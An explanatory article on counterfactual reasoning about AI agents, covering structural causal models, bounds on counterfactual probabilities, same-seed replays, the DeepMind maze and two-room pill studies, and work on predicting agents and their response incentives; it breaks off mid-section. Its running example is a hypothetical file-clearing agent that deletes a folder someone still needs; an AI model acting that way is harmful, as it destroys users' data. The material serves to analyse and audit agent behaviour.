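# Counterfactual queries about AI agents: estimating what a system would have done had a variable been set differently

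## What a counterfactual query asks and how a causal model answers it

A counterfactual query about an AI agent is a question about what the agent would have done in a past situation if one thing had been different. An AI agent here is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, whether it steers a figure through a simulated maze or types commands on a company's server. Suppose an agent that clears old files comes to a folder somebody still needs, sees no warning, and deletes it. One counterfactual query is whether the agent would still have deleted the folder if a warning had appeared.

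If a warning would have stopped the agent from deleting the folder, the lack of one helps explain the loss, and adding warnings seems like a sensible fix. If the agent would have deleted the folder anyway, an investigator has to look for another cause, probably in the agent itself. The log alone can't show which is true, because it records only the run without the warning. Statisticians have studied questions like this for a century, mostly about crops and patients, and their notation works for AI agents almost unchanged.

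### The pieces of a causal model

A variable is anything that can take more than one value. The question about the folder has two variables. The warning, Y, is 1 if a warning appears and 0 if not. The action, X, is 1 if the agent goes ahead and 0 if it holds back. Everything else that affects the action goes into the noise, U, which need not be random. U includes the wording of the agent's instructions, the contents of its memory and the random numbers it draws while choosing, as long as the model has no separate variable for them. What counts as noise depends on what the person building the model can observe. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patient's DNA, which one physician can read and use while another has to treat it as an unknown. Similarly, a developer who logs an agent's random numbers can make them a variable,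 while an outside investigator has to leave them in U.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable from its causes and a noise term, together with the probability of each value of the noise. A toy model of the file-clearing agent needs two equations (the numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy):

- Y = 1 if the operators' coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise.
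- X = 1 if Y = 0 and U is above 3, or if Y = 1 and U is above 8. Otherwise X = 0.

U is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the coin does not affect it. One can think of U as how strongly the agent leans towards deletion on this occasion. A warning raises the threshold for deletion from 3 to 8.

An intervention forces a variable to a value. The symbol do(Y = 1) means replacing the equation for Y with Y = 1 and leaving everything else unchanged, including the noise. The potential response X_y(u) is the value X would take, for noise u, if Y were forced to y. When u is 6, X_0(6) = 1 and X_1(6) = 0, so the agent deletes the folder if no warning appears and keeps it if one does. We can compute both values from the model, although a real run can show only one.

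The notation began in farming. Splawa-Neyman (1990), in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, the English version of a Polish essay of 1923, gave every plot in a field an "unknown potential yield" for each crop variety, although a plot can only carry one variety at a time. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, took the idea beyond randomised experiments, to studies in which nobody assigns the treatment by lot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl came to it from the side of equations: Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the potential response as the solution for the outcome once a constant has replaced the forced variable's equation. (Pearl, like most textbooks, uses the letters the other way round and writes Y_x(u).)

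### Seeing, doing and imagining

We can ask three similar-sounding questions about the agent and its warnings. The first is how often the agent went ahead in the logged runs where a warning was on the screen. This is an ordinary conditional probability, P(X = 1 | Y = 1), and records are enough to answer it. The second is how often the agent will go ahead if the operators put a warning in front of it. This is the interventional rate, P(X = 1 | do(Y = 1)), and estimating it takes an experiment or assumptions that stand in for one. The third, and the only counterfactual query, is what would have happened in a run that has already taken place. For a run in which the agent got no warning and went ahead, the query is P(X_1 = 1 | Y = 0, X = 1), the probability that it would still have gone ahead with a warning. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations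 of Causal Inference*, call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining.

Observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value can give different results when another factor links the variable to the outcome. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from DeepMind, showed this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze that had a reward pill at one end of the T. During the agent's training, the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. With the same pairing in place, the agent turned left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left, as an agent that followed the pill would. When the researchers placed the pill on the left regardless of the floor, the agent turned left only 53.6% of the time, because it had been following the floor. A second agent, trained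 on all four combinations of floor and pill, still turned left 99.6% of the time under the same intervention. Similarly, if logs show that the file-clearing agent seldom deletes a folder after a warning, an operator can't conclude that warnings prevent deletion if they mostly appear on folders the agent would have spared anyway.

The difference between doing and imagining is harder to see. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But since you lost, the coin must have landed tails, and guessing tails would have won you the money. The counterfactual effect is therefore $10,000. The two effects differ because only the counterfactual one takes into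 account how the coin actually landed.

English grammar marks a related difference. Almost everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but hardly anyone accepts that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. Pearl explains the contrast by what each sentence holds fixed. The first adds evidence and keeps Kennedy's death as a fact, while the second changes the model and leaves open whether Kennedy dies. The same distinction applies to the file-clearing agent. If there was a warning after all, the agent certainly ignored it, because the folder is gone, but this doesn't settle whether the agent would have ignored a warning if there had been one.

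This is also why the subscripts are needed, since the do symbol cannot represent two values of the same variable. A University of Edinburgh lecture on causality uses the example of a student who waited 40 minutes at one campus bar and wonders how long the wait would have been at another. Conditioning on a 40-minute wait while writing do(other bar) uses one variable for both the actual wait and the hypothetical one. For the agent, P(X = 1 | do(Y = 1), X = 1) is 1 regardless of what the agent would have done with a warning. Writing X for what the agent did and X_1 for what it would have done with a warning keeps the two separate.

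### Abduction, action, prediction

Given a complete model, we can answer a counterfactual query mechanically in three steps, and the toy model is small enough to work through on paper.

Abduction means inferring the noise, U, from what happened. The agent went ahead without a warning, which it does only when U is above 3, so U is one of the seven numbers from 4 to 10, all equally likely given the run. Action means replacing the equation for Y with Y = 1. Prediction means computing the result with the remaining values of U. With a warning, the agent goes ahead only if U is 9 or 10, which are two of the seven values, so the probability that it would have gone ahead with a warning is 2/7, or about 29%.

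An experimenter who shows the agent warnings in fresh runs will find that it goes ahead in 2 runs out of 10. Both figures are correct.

| Noise U | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | holds back | holds back |
| 4 to 8 | goes ahead | holds back |
| 9 or 10 | goes ahead | goes ahead |

The experimental rate averages over all three rows. The counterfactual query excludes the top row, because an agent in that row would not have deleted the folder. The deletion is evidence that the agent was in a bolder state at the time. Had it held back without a warning, the same steps would have put U between 1 and 3 and given a counterfactual probability of zero. Weighted by how often each situation occurs, the two answers average to the experimental rate: 7/10 × 2/7 + 3/10 × 0 = 2/10.

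The other 5/7 is the probability that a warning would have saved the folder. Epidemiologists and courts call this kind of quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm would not have occurred without an exposure, given that both occurred. Here the exposure is the missing warning.

In the toy model a coin decides who gets a warning, so the absence of one carries no information about U, but in other cases it often would. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary disease that a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to. A drug saves the resistant patients and kills the rest, and doctors mostly give it to people with a symptom that only resistant patients show. If everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive. Among the patients who did not get it and died, only about 2% would have survived with it. Going without the drug and dying are each evidence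 that a patient lacked resistance, and abduction has to use both facts.

A change that would have prevented one accident may be a bad policy in general, so an investigator who finds such a change has not yet shown that it should be adopted. A 2025 tutorial on counterfactuals in machine learning from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, gives the example of an eye treatment that prevents blindness in 99% of patients and causes it in the 1% who have a rare condition. Without treatment, patients with the condition keep their sight and the rest go blind. A patient who goes blind after treatment must have had the condition, and would certainly have kept their sight untreated. But treating nobody would blind 99% of patients.

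The MPI-SWS tutorial classes counterfactual explanation, a popular machine learning technique, as answering an interventional question rather than a counterfactual query in this sense. For example, when a bank's program refuses a loan, the technique might show the applicant that an income 5,000 euros higher would have changed the decision. It does this by putting new values into the program and reading off the output. It infers nothing about the noise behind this applicant's circumstances, and it leaves the applicant's savings unchanged, although somebody who had earned more would probably have saved more.

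### When experiments cannot settle the answer

Everything so far assumed that the equations are known, but an investigator rarely has them. The operators of the file-clearing agent can measure that it goes ahead in 7 out of 10 runs without a warning and in 2 out of 10 with one, but other equations give the same rates. For example, an agent could go ahead without a warning if U is above 3, as before, but with a warning only if U is 1 or 2. This behavior would be strange, but the rates would still be 7/10 and 2/10. Given that this agent went ahead without a warning, the probability that it would have gone ahead with one is zero.

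The answer to a counterfactual query can depend on why a usual pattern has exceptions. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; originally 1994) illustrates this with Ann and Bob. Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent, and the query is how likely Bob would have been to come if Ann had. Two explanations for his exceptions fit the same attendance record but give different answers. If the exceptions come from illness or deadlines, the answer is 90%. If they come from fits of anger, in which he does the opposite of whatever Ann does, then both staying home proves that he is not angry tonight, and the answer is 100%.

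Balke and Pearl also show how to find the range of answers that the rates allow. With one yes-or-no cause and one yes-or-no action, the noise can only sort runs into four types, however complicated it is: the agent goes ahead either way, only without a warning, only with one, or never. If c is the share of runs in which it goes ahead either way, the measured rates fix the shares of the other three types, in order, at 7/10 − c, 2/10 − c and 1/10 + c. No share can be negative, so c lies between 0 and 2/10. The counterfactual probability is c divided by 7/10, the share of runs in which the agent goes ahead without a warning, so it lies between 0 and 2/7. More generally, if the agent goes ahead at rate p without a warning and at rate q with one, the probability lies between (p + q − 1)/p and q/p, cut off at 0 and 1.

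An extra assumption can reduce the possible answers to one. If a warning never provokes an agent into a deletion that it would otherwise have avoided, the "only with a warning" type is empty, c must be 2/10, and the answer is exactly 2/7. Statisticians call such a quantity identified, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one value. The toy model satisfied the extra assumption because its warning only ever raised the threshold for deletion. The assumption is plausible for a real agent but far from guaranteed, since a warning might draw the agent's attention to a folder it would otherwise have skipped.

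In the worst case, the rates of action with and without a warning don't help answer the counterfactual query at all. Suppose U is now a fair coin flip, 1 or 0. In model 1, the agent's action equals U whether or not there is a warning. In model 2, the action equals U without a warning and the opposite of U with one. Both models predict that the agent goes ahead half the time on average, with or without a warning, so more trials can't distinguish them. But if an agent went ahead without a warning, so that U was 1, model 1 implies that it would certainly have gone ahead with a warning too, while model 2 implies that it would certainly have held back.

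This pair is adapted from an example in Bareinboim and colleagues about a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died under one set of equations but would have lived under the other. They prove that for almost every structural causal model, some counterfactual question remains open even when the result of every possible experiment is known. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. One kind of exception matters for software. If an action depends only on the warning, there is no unknown noise, and an experiment also gives the counterfactual answer. The theorem allows counterfactual conclusions in other cases too, but they require assumptions beyond the data, such as the assumption that warnings never provoke the action.

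Splawa-Neyman faced this difficulty when the notation was first introduced. He needed the correlation between the yields that two varieties would give on the same plot, but saw no direct way to calculate it, since no plot shows both yields. He advised taking the correlation as 1 and accepting that the estimated error might be too large. The two coin models differ in the same quantity. The correlation between what the agent does unwarned and what it does warned is +1 in model 1 and −1 in model 2. Wang and colleagues state as a general rule that even a randomised experiment does not reveal how potential outcomes depend on one another.

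When nobody can record or reconstruct an agent's noise, an investigator with unlimited fresh runs can report the interventional rates and the range of counterfactual probabilities they allow. Anyone who gives a single figure within that range should state the assumption behind it.

### Restarting a program

Pearl explains that no trial can measure the fraction of recovered patients who would not have recovered untreated, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Software is unusual because engineers can often run both tests. They can copy a program's memory and files at a chosen moment and later restart it from that copy, with or without a change, which is called a replay.

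What a replay can show depends on whether it reuses the original random draws. Déletang and colleagues write both the agent and its surroundings as functions of their previous state and of a random seed, the number from which a program generates its apparently random behaviour. Reusing the seed repeats the run exactly, while a new seed produces a fresh run. If the analyst keeps the seed but changes one thing partway through, the result is a branch that shares the original's history up to that point. This same-noise replay shows the potential response X_y(u) directly, and abduction is unnecessary because u is already recorded. One such replay would distinguish the two coin models, which a million fresh trials could not. Déletang and colleagues call the results of such replays "empirically grounded counterfactuals".

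Restarting from the same state is not enough to answer a counterfactual query if the random draws are made again. *What is a counterfactual*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in a dice game one has to know whether the changed run uses the same roll or a different one. Making new draws, called resampling, returns the coin agents to a probability of one half each. In a language model, the draws select each successive token (a word or piece of a word). *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes earlier work that models this sampling as a structural causal model.

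Resampling is still much more informative than running fresh trials on unrelated tasks, because the saved state fixes the instructions, the conversation so far and the files, which would otherwise account for much of the noise. Suppose the operators replay the deletion a hundred times with nothing changed and the agent deletes the folder every time. Then p is 1 in the formula for the range, both ends of the range equal q, and the deletion rate in replays with a warning is the counterfactual probability, apart from sampling error. If the agent instead deletes the folder in 90% of the unchanged replays and in 30% of those with a warning, the counterfactual probability lies between 22% and 33%. It therefore helps to run the unchanged replay first, and more than once.

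Simulating the alternative requires a copy of the agent and a believable copy of its surroundings. The surroundings are hard to copy because web pages change, other people react, and a saved state seldom includes either. Déletang and colleagues name two situations in which an analyst cannot simulate the alternative: the agent acts in the real world and no realistic simulation exists, or the agent is a proprietary system that the analyst may not freely run. In both situations, the analyst has to infer the noise from what they know about similar agents.

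## A simulated agent observed only once

Déletang and colleagues worked through a small example in which the analyst can't rerun the agent and must rely on knowledge of similar agents. An unknown agent is observed once, entering one of two rooms and picking up a red pill. They calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would also have picked up a red pill in the other room. The calculation is simple, but it depends on assumptions about the agent's random draws and about what other agents are like. The assumption about other agents can change the answer a great deal.

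### Small models built from simulated runs

The agents in the DeepMind study are neural networks that move through two-dimensional grid worlds, one square at a time, and collect pills. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The network's last layer gives a probability for each possible move, and the program draws a move at random according to those probabilities. The same agent in the same position can therefore act differently in two runs.

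In the study, a trainer builds an agent, and an analyst investigates it without knowing how the trainer built it. The analyst has a simulator and a few stock agents to compare it with. The simulator produces rollouts, which are complete simulated runs, and can replay them with or without a change.

A rollout records more detail than an analyst wants to reason about, so the analyst reduces it to a few variables, such as where the pill was and which way the agent turned. The analyst then writes down which variables may affect which others and estimates the probabilities by counting. Déletang and colleagues add one imaginary case for each possible outcome before counting (a flat Dirichlet prior). If an agent turned left in all of 250 rollouts, its estimated probability of turning left is then 251/252, or 0.996, rather than 1. For situations that the agent would never reach by itself, the analyst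 intervenes to create the situation and runs separate rollouts from there.

The T-shaped maze shows why the analyst has to intervene at all. With the pill on the left, agent A (the one that followed the floor) went left with probability 0.996 when the analyst only watched and 0.536 under intervention. Both figures are averages over the two floors, with different weights. If T is the side the agent chose, R the side of the pill and F the floor, then

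P(T = l | R = l) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) × P(F = f | R = l)

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) × P(F = f)

In the runs that the analyst only watched, a pill on the left always came with a sand floor, so the estimate of 0.996 reflects sand alone. The intervention weights sand and grass equally, giving 0.536, which is half of 0.996 plus half of about 0.076. The agent must therefore have walked away from a left-hand pill on grass more than nine times out of ten. Watching more of the original runs could not have shown this, because they never included a left-hand pill on grass.

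Forcing the floor gave the matching result. Agent A went to the side that went with the floor in 99.6% of runs for one floor and 98.7% for the other, while agent B, which followed the pill, split its choices about evenly. (The table of results pairs grass with left, although the text pairs it with right, so one of them has the letters the wrong way round.)

In another maze, two agents performed similarly, although only one had an internal memory. The cue for which way to turn at the far end of a wide corridor was a patch of floor at the start, which was out of sight by the time the agent had to turn. Both agents ended up on the correct side in at least 97% of runs. The agent without memory did this by walking along the wall on the side where it would later have to turn. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall, the agent with memory still finished on the correct side in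 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory did so in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other.

### One red pill

All of these results are interventional rates. Of the study's six cases, only the one with two rooms concerns a particular run. The rooms are identical, and each has a gate, a red pill and a green pill. At the start of an episode, one of the gates opens at random, and the episode ends when the agent picks up a pill. The analyst assumes there are two types of agent, those that love red pills and those that love green ones.

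The model has three variables. A is the type of the agent (re or gr), D is the open door (l or r) and R is the colour of the pill it picks up (re or gr). A and D both affect R, and neither affects the other. The analyst never observes A, which would otherwise have been part of the noise, but giving it a variable of its own makes it possible to reason about. Suppose the left gate opened and the agent took the red pill. The query is then

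P(R_{D=r} = re | D = l, R = re)

where R_{D=r} is the potential response of R when the right door is forced open.

To fill in the probabilities, the researchers trained one reference agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and ran both in the simulator. They gave each agent type and each door a prior probability of one half. Their reported results imply that the red-loving agent took the red pill with probability 0.996 and the green-loving agent took it with probability 0.004, whichever door was open.

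Abduction here means working out the agent's type from the pill it took. By Bayes' rule,

P(A = re | D = l, R = re) = (0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996

The action step forces D to r, and prediction averages over the two types:

P(R_{D=r} = re | D = l, R = re) = 0.996² + 0.004² = 0.992

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which covers the case where the agent prefers red and would have taken red again. The second term covers the case where the agent prefers green, took the red pill by mistake, and would have made the same mistake in the other room.

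The original paper's formula swaps the two doors. In the story, the right door is open and the analyst wonders about the left, while the formula has the left door open and forces the right. The swap is harmless here because the rooms are identical, but the paper's general definition of a counterfactual contains the same swap, and there it could mislead. In the prose, Y was y and the question is what would have happened had it been y′. The formula, P(X_y = x | Y = y′), instead forces y and conditions on Y = y′. It also leaves out what the agent did. If the query about the rooms left out the pill in the same way, it would be P(R_{D=r} = re | D = l), which is 0.5, because which door is open gives no information about the agent's taste.

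### Fresh draws or shared noise

The answer falls short of 1 because the reference agents appear to take the wrong pill 0.4% of the time, but these mistakes may come entirely from the imaginary cases added before counting. Déletang and colleagues don't give the number of rollouts for this case, but they used 1,000 in the T-shaped maze. The same number here, divided evenly among the four combinations of type and door, would give 250 for each, and 250 rollouts without a mistake produce 0.996 under their counting rule.

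The true rate could also be higher than 0.4%. By a common rule of thumb, 250 runs without a mistake are compatible with a mistake rate of up to about 1.2%, which would lower the answer to 0.976. The researchers acknowledge that they did not quantify this kind of uncertainty and recommend adding confidence intervals.

Even if the 0.996 is exactly right, multiplying it by itself assumes that, once we know the agent's type, the fact that it made no mistake behind the left door has no bearing on whether it would have made one behind the right. But Balke and Pearl argue that in a counterfactual query the noise should be the same in the actual and the imagined world. The model with A, D and R has no equation for how the noise produces mistakes, so the mistakes behind the two doors could be related in any way that fits the rates.

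We can calculate how much this matters. Let j be the share of draws for which a red-loving agent would take the red pill behind either door. It takes the wrong pill on 0.4% of draws behind the left door and on 0.4% behind the right. If these are always different draws, j is 0.992, and if they are always the same draws, j is 0.996. Let k be the share of draws for which a green-loving agent would take the red pill behind either door. This lies between 0 and 0.004 for the same reason. An agent of unknown type takes the red pill behind the left door half the time, so the answer to the query is

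(0.5 × j + 0.5 × k) / 0.5 = j + k

| Mistakes behind the two doors | j | k | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| never on the same draw | 0.992 | 0 | 0.992 |
| independent | 0.992016 | 0.000016 | 0.992032 |
| always on the same draw | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1 |

The same data therefore allow any answer from 0.992 to 1, and the published figure is almost at the bottom of that range. The difference hardly matters here because these agents are so consistent. If the reference agents had taken their most frequent colour only 80% of the time, fresh draws would give 0.68, and the range would run from 0.6 to 1.

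### What the reference agents contribute

The range is narrow only because of the two assumed types. If the analyst knew only the average rates, which are 50% red behind either door, the range formula from the file-clearing example would allow any value from 0 to 1.

The assumed shares of the two types matter fairly little. If only one agent in ten loves red, the answer drops from 0.992 to about 0.96. Leaving out a type that exists can distort the answer much more. Some agents might, for example, have learned to take red behind the left door and green behind the right, and be as consistent as the others. This is plausible, since Agent A in the T-shaped maze had picked up a very similar habit. When the left door is open, such an agent looks exactly like one that loves red.

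| Share of agents that follow the door | Probability of red behind the right door |
|---|---|
| none | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.50 |

(The remaining agents are half red-loving and half green-loving, and the draws are fresh.)

Déletang and colleagues concede that counterfactual claims about a particular agent are meaningful only with prior knowledge of a suitable reference population, for example because the agent comes from a group for which data exist. An analyst cannot tell from the calculation whether the population is suitable, and the figure of 0.992 would look just as precise if the analyst had trained the wrong reference agents. Observing a second episode would help much more than improving the calculation. Even if a third of all agents followed the door, the probability that this agent was one of them would fall to about 0.4% if it were seen to take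 red again, this time behind the right door.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

Déletang and colleagues mention another drawback, taken from the statistician Philip Dawid, which is that nobody can verify a counterfactual built this way. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected that counterfactual outcomes are by definition unobservable, and that nobody can test the assumptions people make about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposed a requirement, which he called Jeffreys's Law, that two models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions. The counterfactual in the gated rooms example violates this requirement because the answer depends on whether an agent's mistakes behind the two doors fall on the same draws, which no number of fresh runs can show. The same problem arose with the two coin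 models.

Dawid objected to some causal questions but not others, and he contrasted two about aspirin. Someone with a headache may ask whether aspirin will help, which a trial can answer. Someone who took aspirin and no longer has a headache may ask whether the aspirin was the reason. The question about the pill resembles the second, since it starts from what this agent has already done.

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) replied that the warning is either empty or self-contradictory. If the conclusions have no practical consequences, it does no harm that they depend on untested assumptions. If they have consequences, people can test the assumptions by seeing whether the resulting decisions turn out well. In Pearl's reading, the claim that aspirin cured this headache is shorthand for predicting that aspirin will help the same person next time. Researchers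 could test this by following people through several headaches, provided that the people don't change. Pearl also pointed out that some assumptions about counterfactuals have testable consequences. For example, comparing experimental with non-experimental data can refute the assumption that a treatment never harms anyone.

In the rooms example, Pearl's test means letting the same agent in again with the right-hand door open. This would be a good way to test whether the agent prefers red or chooses according to which door is open, but the second episode has new random draws. Over many such tests, agents that had taken red on the left would take red on the right about 99.2% of the time, whether or not their mistakes fall on the same draws. Pearl's reply therefore works for questions about the agent's lasting preference, but not for questions about the luck of the original run. Dawid would call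 the prediction about the next episode a hypothetical. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he complains that people often misuse the word "counterfactual" for such questions.

The objection is less serious for programs than for patients, because anyone with the agent, the simulator and the original seed could settle the question by replaying the run with the same noise. The analyst in the example could do this too, given access to all three.

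Dawid accepts counterfactuals for questions such as whether the aspirin cured the headache. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) argues that analysing the causes of an observed effect requires them. The answers remain partly arbitrary, and extra information about the problem can reduce this arbitrariness but not always remove it. In the 2023 interview, Dawid said, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

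The philosopher Sander Beckers has proposed a compromise that bears on the choice between fresh draws and shared noise. Pearl assumes that adding hidden variables can make any probabilistic model deterministic. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) argues that these hidden variables need not correspond to anything real. Suppose a process has three possible states with no finer structure, and the outcome equals the state, but somebody records only whether the process was in state 1. If it wasn't, the outcome could be 2 or 3. A hidden variable that determined which would need at least two values, and each would also have to be possible in state 1. State 1 would then come in two versions, which contradicts the assumption that it has no finer structure.

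Beckers therefore keeps the chance in the model. If a model includes every cause, uses only variables that stand for real things, and still leaves the outcome to chance, then the outcomes under different settings are independent. Only one of these outcomes happens, so a link between it and the others would describe nothing in the world. Beckers cites Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil's example of Russian roulette with a choice of two guns, one with six chambers and one with seven. They treat the two guns' results as independent, so a player who survives one learns nothing about how the other would have turned out. For the rooms, this rule gives 0.992032, which is what the DeepMind sum assumes.

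Beckers also found the same rule on both sides of the old dispute over counterfactuals. Dawid suggested it briefly in 2000, for models that include all the relevant factors. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defended counterfactuals against Dawid at the time, adopted an equivalent assumption.

It is less clear that the model of the rooms meets the conditions. Beckers names computer programs, including AI systems, as an important class of cases in which a model can include every cause, because people built the programs. But a model with only A, D and R leaves a lot out. The seed in these grid worlds also sets things such as the starting positions of objects, and if an awkward layout can lead an agent to the wrong pill, the same layout might do so behind both doors.

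A computer generates random draws from a seed by a deterministic procedure. Beckers regards this as an implementation detail that people usually ignore, but Déletang and colleagues make it an explicit part of their simulator. If the question is about the agent's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to moves, it is reasonable to use fresh draws. If the question is about what this program would have done with the random numbers it actually had, the true answer is yes or no, and an analyst without the seed can only say that the probability of yes is between 0.992 and 1.

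### When the analyst knows the agent well

The analyst in this example had seen the agent once but had data on similar agents behind both doors. The opposite situation is also common, as when a company has watched its own agent for months in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far unlimited data of this kind can determine the agent's choices. This question is interventional, since it concerns choices in a changed environment and not a run that has already taken place. But the changed environment raises the same difficulty as the unopened door.

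Their assumptions are generous to the analyst:

- The agent behaves as if it had a world model, meaning a structural causal model of its surroundings.
- The world model is grounded, which means that it gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the original environment.
- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The analyst can observe that utility, a number between 0 and 1, and has seen what follows every available decision.

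The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another under the agent's world model. If the gap is positive in every world model that fits the data, the analyst can rule out the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains.

The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. A variable Z describes blood pressure, and 40% of patients have Z = 1. With treatment 1, all the patients with Z = 1 end up healthy, which is 40% of all patients. With treatment 0, only half of them do, or 20% of all patients. If the hospital deploys the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them, which treatment will the AI prefer?

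For the 40% who had Z = 1 anyway, the second drug changes nothing, so the AI's expectations must match the data. The other 60% are the problem. The data show how they fare at their own blood pressure but not how they would fare with Z forced to 1. The AI's world model must give some answer, and any answer from none of them healthy to all of them healthy fits what the analyst has seen. According to the AI, then, treatment 1 makes between 40% and 100% of patients healthy, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between

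0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8

This range includes both positive and negative values, so the analyst can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match the data exactly. In the first, treatment 1 makes 80% of the new patients healthy and treatment 0 makes 20% healthy. In the second, treatment 1 makes 40% healthy and treatment 0 makes 80% healthy. An AI with the first world model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, but nobody could have told the two AIs apart before the second drug arrived.

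In simple cases like this one, with a yes-or-no outcome and no further information about the patient, their first theorem comes down to a short test. The analyst can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_{d*}(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_{d*}(Z = z)

Here z is the value that the change imposes, Y = 1 means a good outcome, and the subscript on P is the decision taken. The left side is the lowest probability of a good outcome that the agent could assign to d in the new environment, and the right side is the highest it could assign to d*. The test is easier to pass when Z = z was already common in the old environment. With the same recovery rates among patients with Z = 1, the analyst could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the original patients had Z = 1.

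The other results show what kinds of knowledge help. An analyst who knows only that something about Z will change can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. If the agent is also grounded in other environments, where experimenters have already set some of the variables, the range usually narrows. The DeepMind analyst had this advantage because the reference agents had gone through both doors, which provided data on what each type does behind the right one. If they had only gone through the left door, their behaviour alone would not have limited the answer.

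Real agents will seldom satisfy the assumptions exactly, and Bellot and colleagues calculate what happens when some of them hold only approximately. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (measured by total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event), the preference gap can lie anywhere between −0.55 and 0.88, rather than between −0.4 and 0.8. The AI may also have learned to pursue something close to health but not identical to it. If its own measure agrees with the official one in at least 90% of the cases that the official one counts as healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the relation between the two measures is unknown, the AI's behaviour does not constrain the gap.

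Bellot and colleagues prove a theorem about a true counterfactual inside the agent's world model. It concerns whether, according to the agent, a person from one social group would have done better or worse under the same decision by the agent if they had belonged to another group. The expected difference can lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. The agent's behaviour can therefore never prove that the agent believes a decision is unfair in this sense, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair.

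## A grade predictor: whether a decision would respond to a change

We can ask whether an agent's decision about a person would change if the person's race were different, even though the agent's behaviour may never reveal whether it believes the decision is unfair. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this question using an imaginary university that admits applicants based on grades predicted by a program. The university wants the predictions to be accurate but doesn't want race or gender to affect them. The method requires only a diagram of which variables affect which and the assumption that the predictor is as accurate as its inputs allow.

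### A diagram with a decision in it

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what it tries to maximise. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. In the grade example, the predicted grade is the decision, its accuracy is the utility, and everything else is chance. The arrows are:

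- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predictor receives an applicant's gender and high school but not their race. Everitt and colleagues assume that race affects which high school an applicant attends, that the school affects the quality of their education, and that gender has no effect on grades.

The diagram represents a structural causal model in which every variable except the decision has an equation and a noise term. The agent's policy supplies the decision's equation, and we can then define potential responses as before. If D is the prediction and X is the variable we change, D_x(u) is the prediction that a student with noise u would receive if X were set to x. Setting a student's race also changes whatever depends on race, including their school.

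### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if D_x(u) differs from D(u) for at least one value x and one value of the noise u. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, where an optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected utility. The definition requires this of every optimal policy because if one did not respond to race, the university could use it without losing accuracy.

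For example, suppose there are two racial groups, 0 and 1, and two schools, North and South. A student's noise U is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Students in group 0 go to North if U is at most 7, and students in group 1 go there if U is at most 4. Everyone else goes to South. At university, North's students average 80 and South's average 60. If the university scores the predictor by its squared error, the best policy is to predict 80 for students from North and 60 for students from South.

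For a student with U = 6, D_0(6) = 80 and D_1(6) = 60, so the prediction responds to race even though the predictor does not take race as an input. A student with U = 2 attends North either way, so race does not change that student's prediction. One student like the first is enough to satisfy the definition.

### Reading the answer off the diagram

Everitt and colleagues show that one can often rule out a response incentive without knowing any of the numbers. The procedure has two steps.

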